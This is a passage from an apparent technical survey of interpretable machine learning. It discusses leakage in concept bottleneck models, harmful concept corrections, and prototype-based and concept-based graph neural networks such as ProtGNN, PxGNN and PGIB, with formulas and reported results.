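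Raman and colleagues also advise making models smaller and giving concept representations more capacity, for example by using the vectors of concept embedding models. However, those vectors also have more room for leakage.

### Measuring leakage

The simplest measure compares accuracies. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage as

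$$\Lambda = \max(\text{ACC}_f - \text{ACC}_{\text{optimal}},\, 0)$$

where $\text{ACC}_f$ is the model's accuracy and $\text{ACC}_{\text{optimal}}$ is the accuracy of the best possible predictor that knows the true concepts and nothing else. In the tern example, the true concept is the same for both species, so the best predictor is right half the time. The leaky model is always right, and $\Lambda$ is 0.5.

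A positive $\Lambda$ is strong evidence of leakage, unless the model has an open side channel around the concepts, a case that Kalampalikis and colleagues exempt. But a value of 0 is little evidence against leakage. On the knee X-rays with all ten concepts, the joint model's error was 0.42 and the oracle's was 0.16, so a comparison of this kind would find no leakage in a model that leaked heavily in the one-concept test.

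*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) avoids this problem by starting with the concepts that should be useless, those whose true values correlate most weakly with the label. It trains two simple classifiers to predict the label from the first few of these concepts, one using their true values and the other using the model's predicted scores, and takes the difference between the classifiers' F1 scores. A gap near 1 means that the predicted scores for supposedly irrelevant concepts predict the label very well. In the paper's example, this could happen if a model that predicts whether a person is male encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young".

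Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure the information directly. The mutual information $I(A;B)$ is the amount by which knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. Let $C_i$ be the true value of concept $i$, $\hat{C}_i$ its predicted score and $Y$ the label. Leaving aside details of scaling, the two scores rest on the differences

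$$\text{concept-task: } I(\hat{C}_i; Y) - I(C_i; Y) \qquad \text{inter-concept: } I(\hat{C}_i; \hat{C}_j) - I(C_i; C_j)$$

In the tern example, the true concept contains no information about the species and the score contains one bit, so the concept-task leakage is one bit. Inter-concept leakage would appear if the "red bill" score were higher for birds with a forked tail than the real overlap between the two properties justifies. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) proposes another measure based on information theory and checks it on synthetic data.

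### Leakage scores on a dataset with known rules

Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, built a benchmark in which they control the rule that connects concepts with labels. Small images show robots of two fictional types, Glorps and Drents, which differ in body parts such as the head, mouth and feet. Pointy feet make a robot more likely to be a Glorp, but there are ten kinds of foot, and only six occur in training. A realistic annotator would list those six as separate concepts, and the paper calls the resulting set "discovered". The "oracle" set instead has the one foot concept that matters, whether the feet are pointy or flat.

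Both leakage scores were calculated on the discovered concepts for four designs, each trained once. ProbCBM represents each concept as a random variable with a mean and a spread. ECBM, an energy-based model, learns how well images, concepts and labels fit together.

| Model | Concept-task leakage | Inter-concept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck model | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
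| ProbCBM | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| ECBM | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

ECBM's leakage scores look excellent, but they are misleading. The model encodes the image once and uses the encoding separately to detect the concepts and to predict the label. Until someone corrects a concept, it predicts the label from the image and not from the concepts, so the concept scores can contain almost no extra information without affecting the prediction. The concepts listed beside the prediction are then an unfaithful explanation, which the leakage scores can't detect because they only measure what the concepts contain.

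The opposite error is also possible, because extra information in a score doesn't harm the explanation if $f$ ignores it. Skirzyński and colleagues tested whether the models used this information by replacing their concept scores with the models' own answers. For example, if a model scores a concept at 0.6, its answer is "present", and they enter "present" as a user would. None of the model's answers about the concepts have changed, so its prediction shouldn't change either. If accuracy drops, the model was relying on information in the scores that the replacement removed.

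The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the robots whose concepts were overwritten. In the last two columns, CLIP labelled the discovered concepts, and a label-free concept bottleneck model replaces the standard one.

| Model | Own answers | True values | Own answers, CLIP labels | True values, CLIP labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.0 | +27.7 | −11.3 | −14.7 |
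| Concept embedding model | −18.0 | +9.3 | −3.6 | −1.0 |
| ProbCBM | −17.7 | −6.7 | −13.8 | −9.7 |
| ECBM | −6.0 | +3.5 | −44.5 | −43.2 |

The standard model lost no points, although its leakage score was above 0, so it apparently didn't use the extra information. The concept embedding model lost 18 points when the corrections fixed no mistakes. It still gained overall from true values, because the benefit of fixing real mistakes outweighed that loss. With labels from CLIP, no model benefited from true values.

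The same pattern appeared on real images. On Derm7pt, a set of skin-lesion photographs with seven concepts labelled by clinicians, correcting every concept raised the accuracy of a model trained on those labels from 69.0% to 83.8%. A label-free model fell from 69.7% to 60.0% after up to two corrections per image. On 25 species from CUB, giving the models the true value of every concept lowered the label-free model's accuracy from 84.8% to 44.5% and raised that of the model trained on human labels from 39.6% to 70.6%. The latter started low partly because Skirzyński and colleagues used the noisy annotations of individual photographs. The CUB figures come from a single run, but a 40-point drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The label-free model evidently owed most of its accuracy to something other than the concepts.

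### "There was never a bottleneck"

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that leakage follows from how these models are trained. Let $z_j$ be the unit for concept $j$. The concept loss rewards $z_j$ for containing everything needed to predict the concept, but no term penalises it for containing anything else. Because a single real number can hold a great deal of information, $z_j$ could in the worst case encode the whole image and still have a perfect concept loss.

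The obvious fix is to round each predicted concept to 0 or 1. According to Almudévar and colleagues, Havasi and colleagues proposed in 2022 to predict the label from these hard concepts. Both terns then have the value 1 for "red bill", so $f$ can't use it to tell them apart. Another version predicts the concepts in sequence, so that each can depend on the earlier ones. Rounding limits leakage to one bit per concept but doesn't eliminate it. A jointly trained model could still mark "red bill" as absent for every common tern if that helped it predict the species, but this would lower its concept accuracy.

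Kalampalikis and colleagues instead limit the network's connections to a graph, drawn by a person, of which concepts may influence which other concepts and classes. In their clothing example, the class "T-shirt" depends directly on one concept, so the model can't use the score for "summer" to pass along extra evidence for "T-shirt". But the permitted concept's score could still contain information that its label doesn't describe.

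Almudévar and colleagues' own remedy, the minimal concept bottleneck model, adds the missing penalty. A small function predicts the unit from the true concept, and training pulls the unit towards that prediction. For a concept that is either present or absent, the target is fixed at $+3$ or $-3$, and the added loss amounts to

$$\gamma \sum_j \big(z_j - t_j\big)^2 \qquad t_j = \begin{cases} +3 & \text{if concept } j \text{ is present} \\ -3 & \text{if it is absent} \end{cases}$$

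where $\gamma$ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose $z_j$ is the number that a sigmoid turns into the concept's probability. The terns' scores of 0.6 and 0.9 then correspond to $z_j \approx 0.41$ and $2.20$, and the penalties are about 6.7 and 0.6. They reach 0 only if both species have the same value, 3, and then the gap is gone. The model also adds random noise to each unit, which blurs small differences that remain.

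Concepts are also simpler to correct. In an ordinary model, a probability of exactly 1 corresponds to an infinite $z_j$, so Koh and colleagues had to use percentiles of the training scores instead. Here, a user who marks a concept as present sets $z_j to about 3, the value that training pushes it toward when the concept is present. Almudévar and colleagues report that their model is easier to interpret and to correct than the alternatives they tested.

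However, the penalty can only reach 0 if every concept can be determined from the image. When a branch hides the bill, the network has to output a value somewhere between $-3$ and $+3$. If one species sits behind branches more often than another, an in-between value is evidence about the species.

### Whether leakage is always bad

Removing leakage lowers accuracy when the labelled concepts don't determine the label, as with the celebrity photographs. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that labelled concepts are normally incomplete in this way, because labels are expensive and nobody can list every relevant concept in advance. An animal classifier without the concept "scales", for example, will struggle with reptiles. When Espinosa Zarlenga trained models on CUB with fewer and fewer concepts, the models that limit leakage, such as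 independent ones, lost more accuracy than the others.

Skirzyński and colleagues' robot experiments partly support him. With the discovered concepts, which can't describe four of the ten kinds of foot, the concept embedding model was 85.8% accurate and the standard model 77.6%. Perfectly correcting all the concepts narrowed the gap to 87.6% against 85.7%, but neither model beat an ordinary network, which reached 88%. The embedding model had stored the missing information. A simple classifier trained on its vectors for robots with unfamiliar feet recognised pointy feet 99% of the time, while one trained only on familiar feet did so between 30% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. The label predictor had also been trained only on familiar feet, so it could make little use of the leaked information.

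Espinosa Zarlenga also finds the usual complaints about interpretability too vague to test, since the papers that make them rarely specify how to measure it. He adds that with incomplete concepts, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. This seems to confuse explaining why the bird is an Arctic tern, which incomplete concepts can't do, with explaining why the model predicted that it is. If a model predicts from rounded concept values alone, those values are the whole reason for its last step, whether or not the prediction is right. A leaky model may be right more often, but it doesn't give users that assurance, which is a real loss if they want to know what a prediction depends on.

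He doesn't defend all leakage, and he accepts that it can help a model to learn shortcuts, though he regards this as a problem of neural networks in general. His claim is that some leakage is benign, in that the model stays accurate and still responds properly to corrections. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, write out his two conditions for a model with an open side channel $Z$ next to its concepts:

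$$I(Y; Z \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C) \qquad I(Y; C_i \mid C_{-i}) \approx I(Y; \hat{C}_i \mid Z, \hat{C}_{-i})$$

where $C_{-i}$ stands for all concepts except $i$. The first condition, sufficiency, requires the side channel to contain whatever the image $X$ reveals about the label beyond the concepts. The second, localisation, requires the information that belongs to a concept to stay in that concept's score and not spread into the side channel. To get there, Espinosa Zarlenga trains the model to predict the label well when every concept has its true value.

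### Corrections that make things worse

Verghese and colleagues, who include Espinosa Zarlenga himself, prove that the two conditions aren't enough. Even if localisation holds exactly and sufficiency as closely as one likes, correcting a wrong concept can increase the expected error, and by any amount. (The label in the theorem is a number and the error is squared, so "any amount" doesn't carry over to accuracy, which can't fall by more than 100 points.)

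For example, two equally common species might differ only in whether the bill is red or yellow. A tenth of the photographs come from a faulty camera that swaps the two colours, so the concept "red bill" is wrong in exactly those photographs. The side channel records which camera took the picture, and $f$ learns to reverse the concept for the faulty one, so every prediction is correct. Both conditions hold exactly, because the camera adds no information about the species once the true bill colour is known, and $f$ receives the bill colour only through that concept's score. If a user notices that the bill in one of the faulty camera's photographs is really yellow and corrects the concept, $f$ still reverses it and predicts the wrong species.

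Training $f$ on corrected concepts can't solve this by itself. With the faulty camera, "red bill" means a yellow bill before a correction and a red one after it, so $f$ would need to give two different answers for the same input. Either the network would have to stop making the mistake, or $f$ would have to ignore the camera.

People also rarely correct everything. A model can have over a hundred concepts, and a user will check the few that look doubtful. Verghese and colleagues therefore distinguish harm after all concepts have been corrected from harm along the way. Let $\mathcal{R}_S$ be the expected error after the user has corrected the concepts in the set $S$. Correcting them does harm if

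$$\eta(S) = \mathcal{R}_S - \mathcal{R}_\varnothing > 0$$

where $\mathcal{R}_\varnothing$ is the error without corrections. ECBM on the robots is a good illustration. With the oracle concepts, its accuracy was 87.3% without corrections and 91.0% after all of them, which looks like a success. After at most one correction per robot it was 85.0%, and after at most three, 85.4%. A user with little time would have done better to leave the model alone.

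In their experiments, harm was associated with incomplete concept sets. Training on fully corrected concepts reduced the harm once every concept had been corrected, but didn't reliably prevent it when only some had been. They add a second loss that penalises each step at which one more correction raises the error, and report that the two losses together made harmful corrections substantially rarer and less damaging without reducing accuracy on the concepts or the label.

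The disagreement is now narrower. Both papers accept leakage where concepts are incomplete and try to train models so that corrections still help, whereas Almudévar and colleagues want each concept to contain only information about itself. The choice depends on what the explanation is for. If users mostly correct concepts to get better predictions, a leaky model that responds well to corrections may serve them better. If they want to know the reasons for a prediction, it won't, because responding well to corrections doesn't show what else the model used.

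### Attaching pictures to concepts

None of these methods shows a user what the network treats as a red bill. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, by Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, puts prototypes between the image and the concepts to show this.

A segmentation network first cuts the photograph into parts. For each part, the model picks the most similar of its learned prototypes. If $z_i$ is the vector of part $i$ and $e_j$ the vector of prototype $j$, the probability of choosing prototype $j$ is

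$$q(j \mid i) = \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot e_j)}{\sum_k \exp(z_i \cdot e_k)}$$

Each prototype has a list of concepts and a picture, which a decoder generates from the prototype's vector. Each part of the input gets the concepts of the prototype it matched. The model rounds these concept values to 0 or 1 to avoid leakage, then predicts the task label from the concepts of all parts. Training needs both concept labels and task labels.

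The pictures and concept lists form a table that a person can read. If two prototypes have the concept "red bill", then "red bill" means "some part of the image looks like the first picture or the second". If the second picture shows an orange leg, the user can change "red bill" to "absent" for that prototype, which corrects the concept in every photograph that matches it. She can also delete the prototype or add a new one from her own image. In ProtoPDebug, she could only approve or reject what a prototype showed.

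Two details of the training help keep the pictures faithful to the prototypes the model uses. The model turns each prototype's picture back into a vector and uses that vector for the comparison, so a prototype can't contain information that its picture lacks. Halfway through training, the model also replaces every prototype with the closest real image part, much like ProtoPNet's projection step.

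Colamonaco and colleagues report that their models match the accuracy of the best concept bottleneck models and are easier to inspect and correct. They also point out that the model masks everything outside a part before classifying it, so the hidden pixels can't directly influence that part's concepts. But the segmentation network uses the whole photograph to produce the mask, so those pixels could still influence the concepts indirectly.

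The table also doesn't explain why the network matched a prototype to part of a new photograph. A user can see that both show a red bill, but can't tell which property of the bill caused the match. ProtoPNet's prototypes have the same problem.

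## ProtGNN and its successors: prototypes for graphs

ProtoPNet classifies an image by comparing each prototype with the 49 patches of a fixed grid. A graph has no such grid, and the natural parts of a molecule are its connected subgraphs, which vary in size and shape. A chain of 18 atoms has 171 of them, from single atoms to the whole chain. No atom in a molecule has 17 neighbours, but hubs of that size are common in social networks. Such a hub and its neighbours have over 131,000 connected subgraphs, and each further neighbour roughly doubles the number, so comparing a prototype with all of them soon becomes impractical.

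Edges cause another difficulty because each is either present or absent, while training improves a network through small changes. Turning a ring into a chain, for example, means removing a whole edge, which can't be done gradually.

### ProtGNN

*ProtGNN* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) avoids the search at prediction time by comparing whole graphs. An encoder $f$, which can be any common GNN, pools all node vectors into a single vector $h$. Each class has five prototype vectors of the same length as $h$. The network converts the distance between $h$ and each prototype into a similarity with ProtoPNet's formula, and a linear layer adds up the similarities. The similarities need no max-pooling because each graph has only one vector.

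The training loss is

$$\text{classification error} + 0.10\,\text{Clst} + 0.05\,\text{Sep} + 0.01\,\text{Div}$$

The cluster and separation costs are ProtoPNet's, with whole graphs in place of patches. Zhang and colleagues added the diversity cost because some learned prototypes ended up very close together:

$$\text{Div} = \sum_{k} \sum_{\substack{i \neq j \\ p_i,\, p_j \in P_k}} \max\big(0,\ \cos(p_i, p_j) - 0.3\big)$$

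where $P_k$ is the set of prototypes of class $k$. Two prototypes of the same class add to the loss if the angle between them is less than about 73 degrees.

As in ProtoPNet, a prototype can't be viewed until training ties it to an example. Every 50 passes through the training data, ProtGNN replaces each prototype with the vector of a similar subgraph from a training graph of the same class. It finds this subgraph with Monte Carlo tree search, which starts with a whole training graph and removes one node at a time until about five are left. The search favors removing poorly connected outer nodes, so that the rest stays connected. The encoder turns each remaining subgraph into a vector, and the reward $R$ is this vector's similarity to the prototype.

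At each step, the search picks the removal $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + 5\,R(a)\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b C(b)}}{1 + C(a)}$$

where $C(a)$ counts how often the search has tried this removal and $Q(a)$ is the average reward it led to. Suppose the search has tried one removal three times, with an immediate and average reward of 2, and has never tried another, whose immediate reward is 1.5. Their values are about 6.3 and 13.0, so the search explores the second. As the counts grow, the average reward matters more. Each search runs for only 20 iterations, so it finds a similar subgraph but not necessarily the most similar one.

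A user of ProtGNN sees which training subgraphs a new molecule supposedly resembles, but not which of its atoms are responsible. ProtGNN+ adds a subgraph sampler that looks for the matching part. For each prototype $p_k$ and each pair of nodes $i$ and $j$, a small network computes an edge score between 0 and 1:

$$e_{ij} = \sigma\big(\text{MLP}([z_i; z_j; p_k])\big)$$

where $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the nodes' vectors. The scores form an importance mask for that prototype. The sampler learns to maximise

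$$\text{sim}\big(p_k, f(G_s)\big) - 0.01\, \max\Big(0,\ \sum e_{ij} - 10\Big)$$

where $G_s$ is the subgraph selected by the mask. The second term discourages large masks, but only weakly. Exceeding the limit by ten edges costs 0.1, while the similarity can be as high as 9.2.

ProtGNN+ predicts from the similarities of these subgraphs to the prototypes, after the encoder has processed the subgraphs again from scratch. This limits how much the rest of the molecule can influence a match. Some influence remains because the sampler chooses edges using node vectors that already contain information from their surroundings.

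### Accuracy and explanations

Zhang and colleagues tested both versions on five datasets. In MUTAG (188 molecules), the task is to predict whether a molecule causes mutations, and in BBBP (2,039 molecules), whether it crosses the blood-brain barrier. Graph-SST2 and Graph-Twitter contain sentences converted to graphs of words and labelled by sentiment. BA-Shape is an artificial graph containing five-node motifs shaped like houses, and the task is to classify each node by its position in a house or as outside one. The table shows accuracy with two common types of GNN as the encoder.

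| Dataset | GCN | ProtGNN (GCN) | ProtGNN+ (GCN) | GIN | ProtGNN (GIN) | ProtGNN+ (GIN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 73.3% | 76.7% | 73.3% | 93.3% | 90.7% | 91.7% |
| BBBP | 84.6% | 89.4% | 88.0% | 86.2% | 86.5% | 85.9% |
| Graph-SST2 | 89.7% | 89.9% | 89.0% | 92.2% | 92.0% | 92.3% |
| Graph-Twitter | 67.5% | 68.9% | 66.1% | 66.2% | 75.2% | 76.5% |
| BA-Shape | 91.9% | 95.7% | 94.3% | 92.9% | 95.2% | 95.5% |

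With a third type, GAT, ProtGNN was 4.8 percentage points worse than the ordinary network on Graph-Twitter and slightly better on the other four datasets. The individual differences mean little, because each figure averages only three runs and a MUTAG test set has about 19 molecules, so a single molecule changes accuracy by about five points. But prototypes don't seem to reduce accuracy much in general. La Rosa added a different prototype layer to the same three types of GNN, trained each with 15 random seeds, and found the same or higher performance in most configurations.

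Prototypes slow down training. Training on BBBP took 178 seconds for the ordinary network, 506 for ProtGNN and 633 for ProtGNN+. It took more than two hours when Zhang and colleagues replaced the sampler with tree search.

Zhang and colleagues support the explanations only with examples. On MUTAG, the prototypes of the mutagenic class showed carbon rings and nitro groups (one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms). They call such explanations "always faithful" because the explanations take part in the computation. The similarity scores are faithful in this sense, but a user's interpretation of them may not be. ProtGNN compresses the molecule and the prototype's subgraph into vectors of 128 numbers each, and these vectors can be close even if the molecule doesn't contain that subgraph.

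### PxGNN: generating the prototype

In *Towards Prototype-Based Self-Explainable Graph Neural Network*, Dai and Wang (2022) object that tree search is slow and that a piece of a training graph may not represent its class well. Their network, PxGNN, generates its prototype graphs instead. Each prototype consists of one learned vector per node. A small network turns these vectors into node features and uses the features of each pair of nodes to predict how likely they are to share an edge.

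To keep the generated graphs realistic, PxGNN also trains the generator to rebuild real graphs from their encoded nodes. Each prototype starts from a real graph near the centre of a cluster within the class, and a loss term penalises large distances from that graph. PxGNN keeps an edge of the starting graph if its predicted probability is above 0.2, and adds a new edge only if its probability is above 0.8.

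PxGNN then encodes the generated graphs and the new graph with the same encoder and predicts a weighted average of the nearest prototypes' classes. The user therefore sees the same generated graphs that the encoder receives, rather than illustrations added afterwards. But like ProtGNN, PxGNN compares whole graphs, so a user can't see which part of a molecule matched.

PxGNN was about as accurate as ordinary networks, with 87.1% on MUTAG against 86.4% for a GCN. In the same comparison, ProtGNN was less accurate than the GCN on all four datasets, although Dai and Wang had to adapt it for two of them. They also had a separately trained GNN classify the prototypes. On MUTAG, its average confidence in the correct class was 94.5% for PxGNN's prototypes and 55.9% for ProtGNN's, where guessing would give 50%. ProtGNN's score may be low because its prototypes are small fragments and the GNN was trained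 on whole molecules.

A better test compares learned prototypes with known true ones. Dai and Wang built a dataset for this, Syn-SST, by choosing five sentence graphs per class from Graph-SST2 as the true prototypes and making 20 noisy versions of each, with changed structure and added or removed nodes. They also used BA-Shapes, the artificial graph with houses, where the house is the true prototype for three of the four node classes. The table gives the distance between learned and true prototypes after a separate network encoded both. For the post-hoc methods, PGExplainer and SubgraphX, the prototypes are the important parts of a typical graph from each class.

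| Method | Distance on BA-Shapes | Distance on Syn-SST |
|---|---|---|
| PxGNN | 0.105 | 2.231 |
| SubgraphX | 0.364 | 2.936 |
| PGExplainer | 0.606 | 2.884 |

PxGNN came closest on both, but its lead on Syn-SST was much smaller. The distances have no natural scale, so it is hard to judge whether 2.231 is close without knowing how far apart two different true prototypes are. The comparison does not include ProtGNN. Dai and Wang used the true prototypes only for evaluation, so the result shows how close a network can get to known prototypes from class labels alone.

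### PGIB: compressing the graph first

*Interpretable Prototype-based Graph Information Bottleneck* (Seo, Kim and Park, 2023) criticises ProtGNN for comparing prototypes with the whole graph. Carbon rings are common in MUTAG's molecules, and in the paper's example, ProtGNN's prototype for the mutagenic class contains many rings but no nitro group.

Their network, PGIB, first tries to discard everything irrelevant. It computes a probability $p_i$ of keeping each node $i$ and replaces the vectors of the other nodes with noise:

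$$z_i = \lambda_i h_i + (1 - \lambda_i)\,\epsilon \qquad \lambda_i \sim \text{Bernoulli}(p_i)$$

where $h_i$ is the node's vector after message passing, $\lambda_i$ is 1 with probability $p_i$ and 0 otherwise, and $\epsilon$ is random noise with the same mean and spread as the node vectors. PGIB pools the results into one vector and compares it with the prototypes. To decide which nodes to keep, it builds on the information bottleneck, which minimises

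$$-I(Y; G_{\text{sub}}) + \beta\, I(G; G_{\text{sub}})$$

The first term rewards a subgraph $G_{\text{sub}}$ for containing information about the label $Y$. The second penalises it for containing information about the original graph $G$, so the subgraph with the lowest loss contains little beyond what is needed to predict the label. PGIB starts with seven prototypes per class and regularly merges the most similar ones.

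The better of its two variants reached 85.5% on MUTAG, against 80.5% for both ProtGNN and an ordinary GIN, and it had the highest accuracy on three other datasets. Seo and colleagues tested the selected subgraphs on four molecular properties. Accuracy fell by 38 to 54 percentage points when the network kept only the half of the nodes it ranked most important, and by 64 to 80 points when it kept only the other half. No other method they tested did better, but the selected half was not enough to make the prediction, and the test doesn't measure whether the prototypes matter.

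Other information can also reach PGIB's prediction in two ways. First, PGIB adds the noise after message passing, so a node it keeps already carries information from neighbours it discards. The ethanol mask that keeps only the end carbon has the same problem. Second, the final layer receives the pooled subgraph vector alongside the similarities, so PGIB can bypass its prototypes, like a concept model with a side channel.

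### GraphOracle: do the prototypes explain a class?

A prototype with a high weight for "mutagenic" should help to explain why the network calls molecules mutagenic in general, and not just in one example. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies*, tested this for ProtGNN and PGIB. They ranked each network's prototypes by how much their weights differed between classes. Then they masked the similarity scores of the top-ranked prototypes, or kept only those, and measured the probability of the correct class. Their main score amounts to

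$$\text{Fidelity}_\Delta = p_{\text{top}} - p_{\text{rest}}$$

where $p_{\text{top}}$ is the average probability when the network keeps only the top-ranked prototypes, and $p_{\text{rest}}$ is the average when it loses them. A good explanation should have a high positive score. The table shows the score in percentage points when half the prototypes count as top-ranked. Liu and colleagues' own model, GraphOracle, uses subgraphs collected from the training graphs by random walks.

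| Dataset | ProtGNN | PGIB | GraphOracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 0.50 | −21.87 | 32.74 |
| Mutagenicity | −0.07 | −10.17 | 20.91 |
| BACE | 4.28 | 3.88 | 26.21 |
| BA-2Motifs | −4.60 | −1.29 | 26.47 |
| BA-LRP | 0.01 | −44.03 | 29.64 |
| HIN | −0.23 | −31.13 | 26.71 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that neither ProtGNN nor PGIB explains classes faithfully. The two networks seem to fail for different reasons. On BA-LRP, masking the top half of PGIB's prototypes changed the probability by less than 0.1 points, while keeping only that half lowered it by 44 points. Liu and colleagues attribute such results to the subgraph vector that PGIB passes to its final layer, which lets it predict well without the top prototypes.

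ProtGNN has no such bypass, so its predictions depend entirely on its prototypes. On Mutagenicity, BA-LRP and HIN, the predictions hardly changed whichever half of the prototypes remained, probably because either half is sufficient. A score near 0 would then suggest that the prototypes are redundant, a problem ProtoPNet also has. This is still bad for users, because the prototypes with the most distinctive weights aren't the ones the prediction depends on most.

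The comparison has weaknesses. Liu and colleagues masked similarity scores, not atoms or bonds, so they didn't test whether the subgraph displayed for a prototype produces the match. Their PGIB was only 54.0% accurate on BA-2Motifs, where guessing would score about 50%, so it had barely learned the task and its prototypes couldn't explain much. GraphOracle also has a loss term that pushes each subgraph towards a single class, which raised its scores on this test. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023) found limitations both in self-explaining GNNs and in the ways of measuring their faithfulness.

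There is little newer evidence about ProtGNN's prototypes. In *Towards Global Counterfactual-Based Self-Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, Zheng, He and Li (2026) adapted ProtGNN to look for changes that would move a graph from one class to the other. The adapted model found no valid change on four of five datasets. This is weak evidence about ProtGNN's ordinary prototypes, because the adaptation changed the training objective.

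### What training on known motifs would require

No published work seems to train graph prototypes on annotated motifs, although the search was limited. *MotifGPL* (2024), which studies urban segregation, projects prototypes onto subgraphs and then describes them by counting the motifs in those subgraphs. Seo and colleagues mention constraints from domain knowledge as future work.

Motif annotations are easier to get than outlines on photographs. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) generates artificial graphs with known motifs, such as triangles and houses. For molecules, a chemist can draw a nitro group once and a program can find every instance. Deciding which motifs are valid reasons is harder, even for MUTAG. Zhang and colleagues count carbon rings and nitro groups as signs of mutagenicity, while Seo and colleagues count only nitro groups, and both cite the same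 1991 chemistry paper. Dai and Wang's target is a carbon ring with nitro groups attached. A prototype of a plain carbon ring would be right by the first definition, wrong by the second and incomplete by the third. The non-mutagenic class has no motif of its own, so it is unclear what its prototypes should show.

Training also needs a rule for which prototype should represent which motif. Suppose a class has two prototypes, A and B, and two motifs, with these invented distances:

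| | Nitro group | Ring |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype A | 1 | 2 |
| Prototype B | 2 | 5 |

If each prototype moves towards its nearest motif, both become nitro groups and none represents the ring. A one-to-one rule would choose the pairing with the smaller total distance. Assigning A to the nitro group and B to the ring gives a total of 6, and the reverse gives 4, so A would become the ring. The assignment could also be soft. *DGPExplainer* (Hu, Fan and Li, 2026), a post-hoc method for graphs that change over time, uses a softmax over similarities to assign each important subgraph to a prototype. It has no annotated motifs, but the same formula could assign annotated ones. If there were more prototypes than motifs, some prototypes would have to stay free, and those could still learn a confound.

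Finally, the loss needs a differentiable measure of how similar a prototype is to its motif. Comparing two graphs exactly means trying different ways of pairing their nodes, of which there are already 120 for two five-node houses, and the result changes in jumps. The simplest substitute is to compare vectors:

$$L_{\text{motif}} = \sum_m \big\| p_{\pi(m)} - f(m) \big\|^2$$

where $f(m)$ is the encoded motif $m$ and $\pi(m)$ is the index of the prototype assigned to it. This is easy to add to ProtGNN, but the cluster cost would work against it by pulling the same prototype towards the vectors of whole molecules. The loss can also reach 0 without giving the prototype the intended meaning, if the encoder gives nitro groups and some irrelevant subgraph the same vector.

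ProtGNN+'s edge scores are differentiable, so they could also be trained directly. A loss could compare the scores for a "nitro" prototype with the actual edges of the nitro group in each molecule. MEGAN trains node and edge masks in a similar way, but without prototypes. Like IAIA-BL's loss for mammograms, this loss would control where the prototype matches but not what it responds to there.

PxGNN might need the fewest changes. It already penalises a prototype for moving away from its starting graph, so one could start the prototype from a known motif and keep the penalty. This would fix the order of the nodes and avoid the problem of pairing them. However, PxGNN would still compare the small motif with whole molecules, so it would also need a way to select the relevant part of the input, such as ProtGNN+'s sampler. PGIB's selection would also work, provided that the final layer no longer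 received the subgraph vector. Otherwise, the network could predict from that vector without using the nitro prototype, even if the prototype were perfect.

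## Concept layers in graph neural networks

Each unit in a concept layer can have its own target from the start, so the layer doesn't need a rule for pairing prototypes with motifs. However, an early concept layer for GNNs had no targets and learned its concepts during training, as SENN does.

### The concept encoder module

GNNs tend to give similar vectors to nodes with similar surroundings. *GCExplainer* (Magister, Kazhdan and colleagues, 2021) uses this to explain a trained network post hoc, by clustering its node vectors and treating each cluster as a concept. *Encoding Concepts in Graph Neural Networks* (Magister, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) moves the clustering into the network, so that the network predicts the label from the clusters.

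Their concept encoder module takes the vector $h_i$ of each node after the last round of message passing and computes

$$\tilde{q}_i = \text{softmax}(h_i) \qquad q_{iu} = \frac{\tilde{q}_{iu}}{\max_j \tilde{q}_{ju} + \varepsilon}$$

where $u$ numbers the entries of the vector and the maximum runs over the nodes. Rounding the entries of $q_i$ to 0 or 1 gives the node a code, and nodes with the same code share a concept. Suppose there are only two nodes, with vectors $(-1.2, 2.3)$ and $(2.2, 1.8)$. Softmax turns these into $(0.03, 0.97)$ and $(0.60, 0.40)$. Dividing by the largest value in each position gives $(0.05, 1.00)$ and $(1.00, 0.41)$, so the codes are 01 and 10. Vectors with $m$ entries allow up to $2^m$ codes, so users only have to set an upper limit on the number of concepts.

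A small network that relies on few concepts then predicts a node's label from $q_i$, or a whole graph's label from the average of all $q_i$. This network also yields short logical rules. On BA-Shapes, the artificial graph with houses, one rule is that a node belongs to the middle of a house if it has either of two concepts, "middle node near the edge that attaches the house" or "middle node on the far side". People name each concept by looking at the five nodes closest to its cluster's centre, each drawn with its surroundings.

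The codes and the rules use rounded values, but the final network receives the unrounded $q_i$. Two nodes with the same concept can therefore get different predictions, and Magister and colleagues don't test for this leakage. The rules alone classified at least 90% of the nodes correctly on the artificial datasets, so the rounded concepts probably contain most of the information needed to classify those nodes.

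### Purity and completeness

Purity is based on the graph edit distance, the number of changes to nodes and edges needed to turn one graph into another. A ring of five atoms is at distance 1 from a chain of five, because removing one bond opens the ring. The purity of a concept is the distance between its most typical example and the next two. A score of 0 is perfect, whereas higher scores are better in Nauta and colleagues' measure of the same name. The module's scores were close to 0, but Magister and colleagues report the scores of the best concepts and leave out neighbourhoods with more than 10 to 13 nodes, so this is weak evidence about a typical concept.

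Completeness is the accuracy of a decision tree that predicts the label from the concepts alone. The module's completeness was up to about 12 percentage points higher than that of *GCExplainer*. The comparison may favour the module, because the tree received only a cluster number from *GCExplainer* but a whole concept encoding from the module. High completeness also doesn't mean the concepts are meaningful, because a unit that copied the network's answer would have completeness equal to the network's accuracy.

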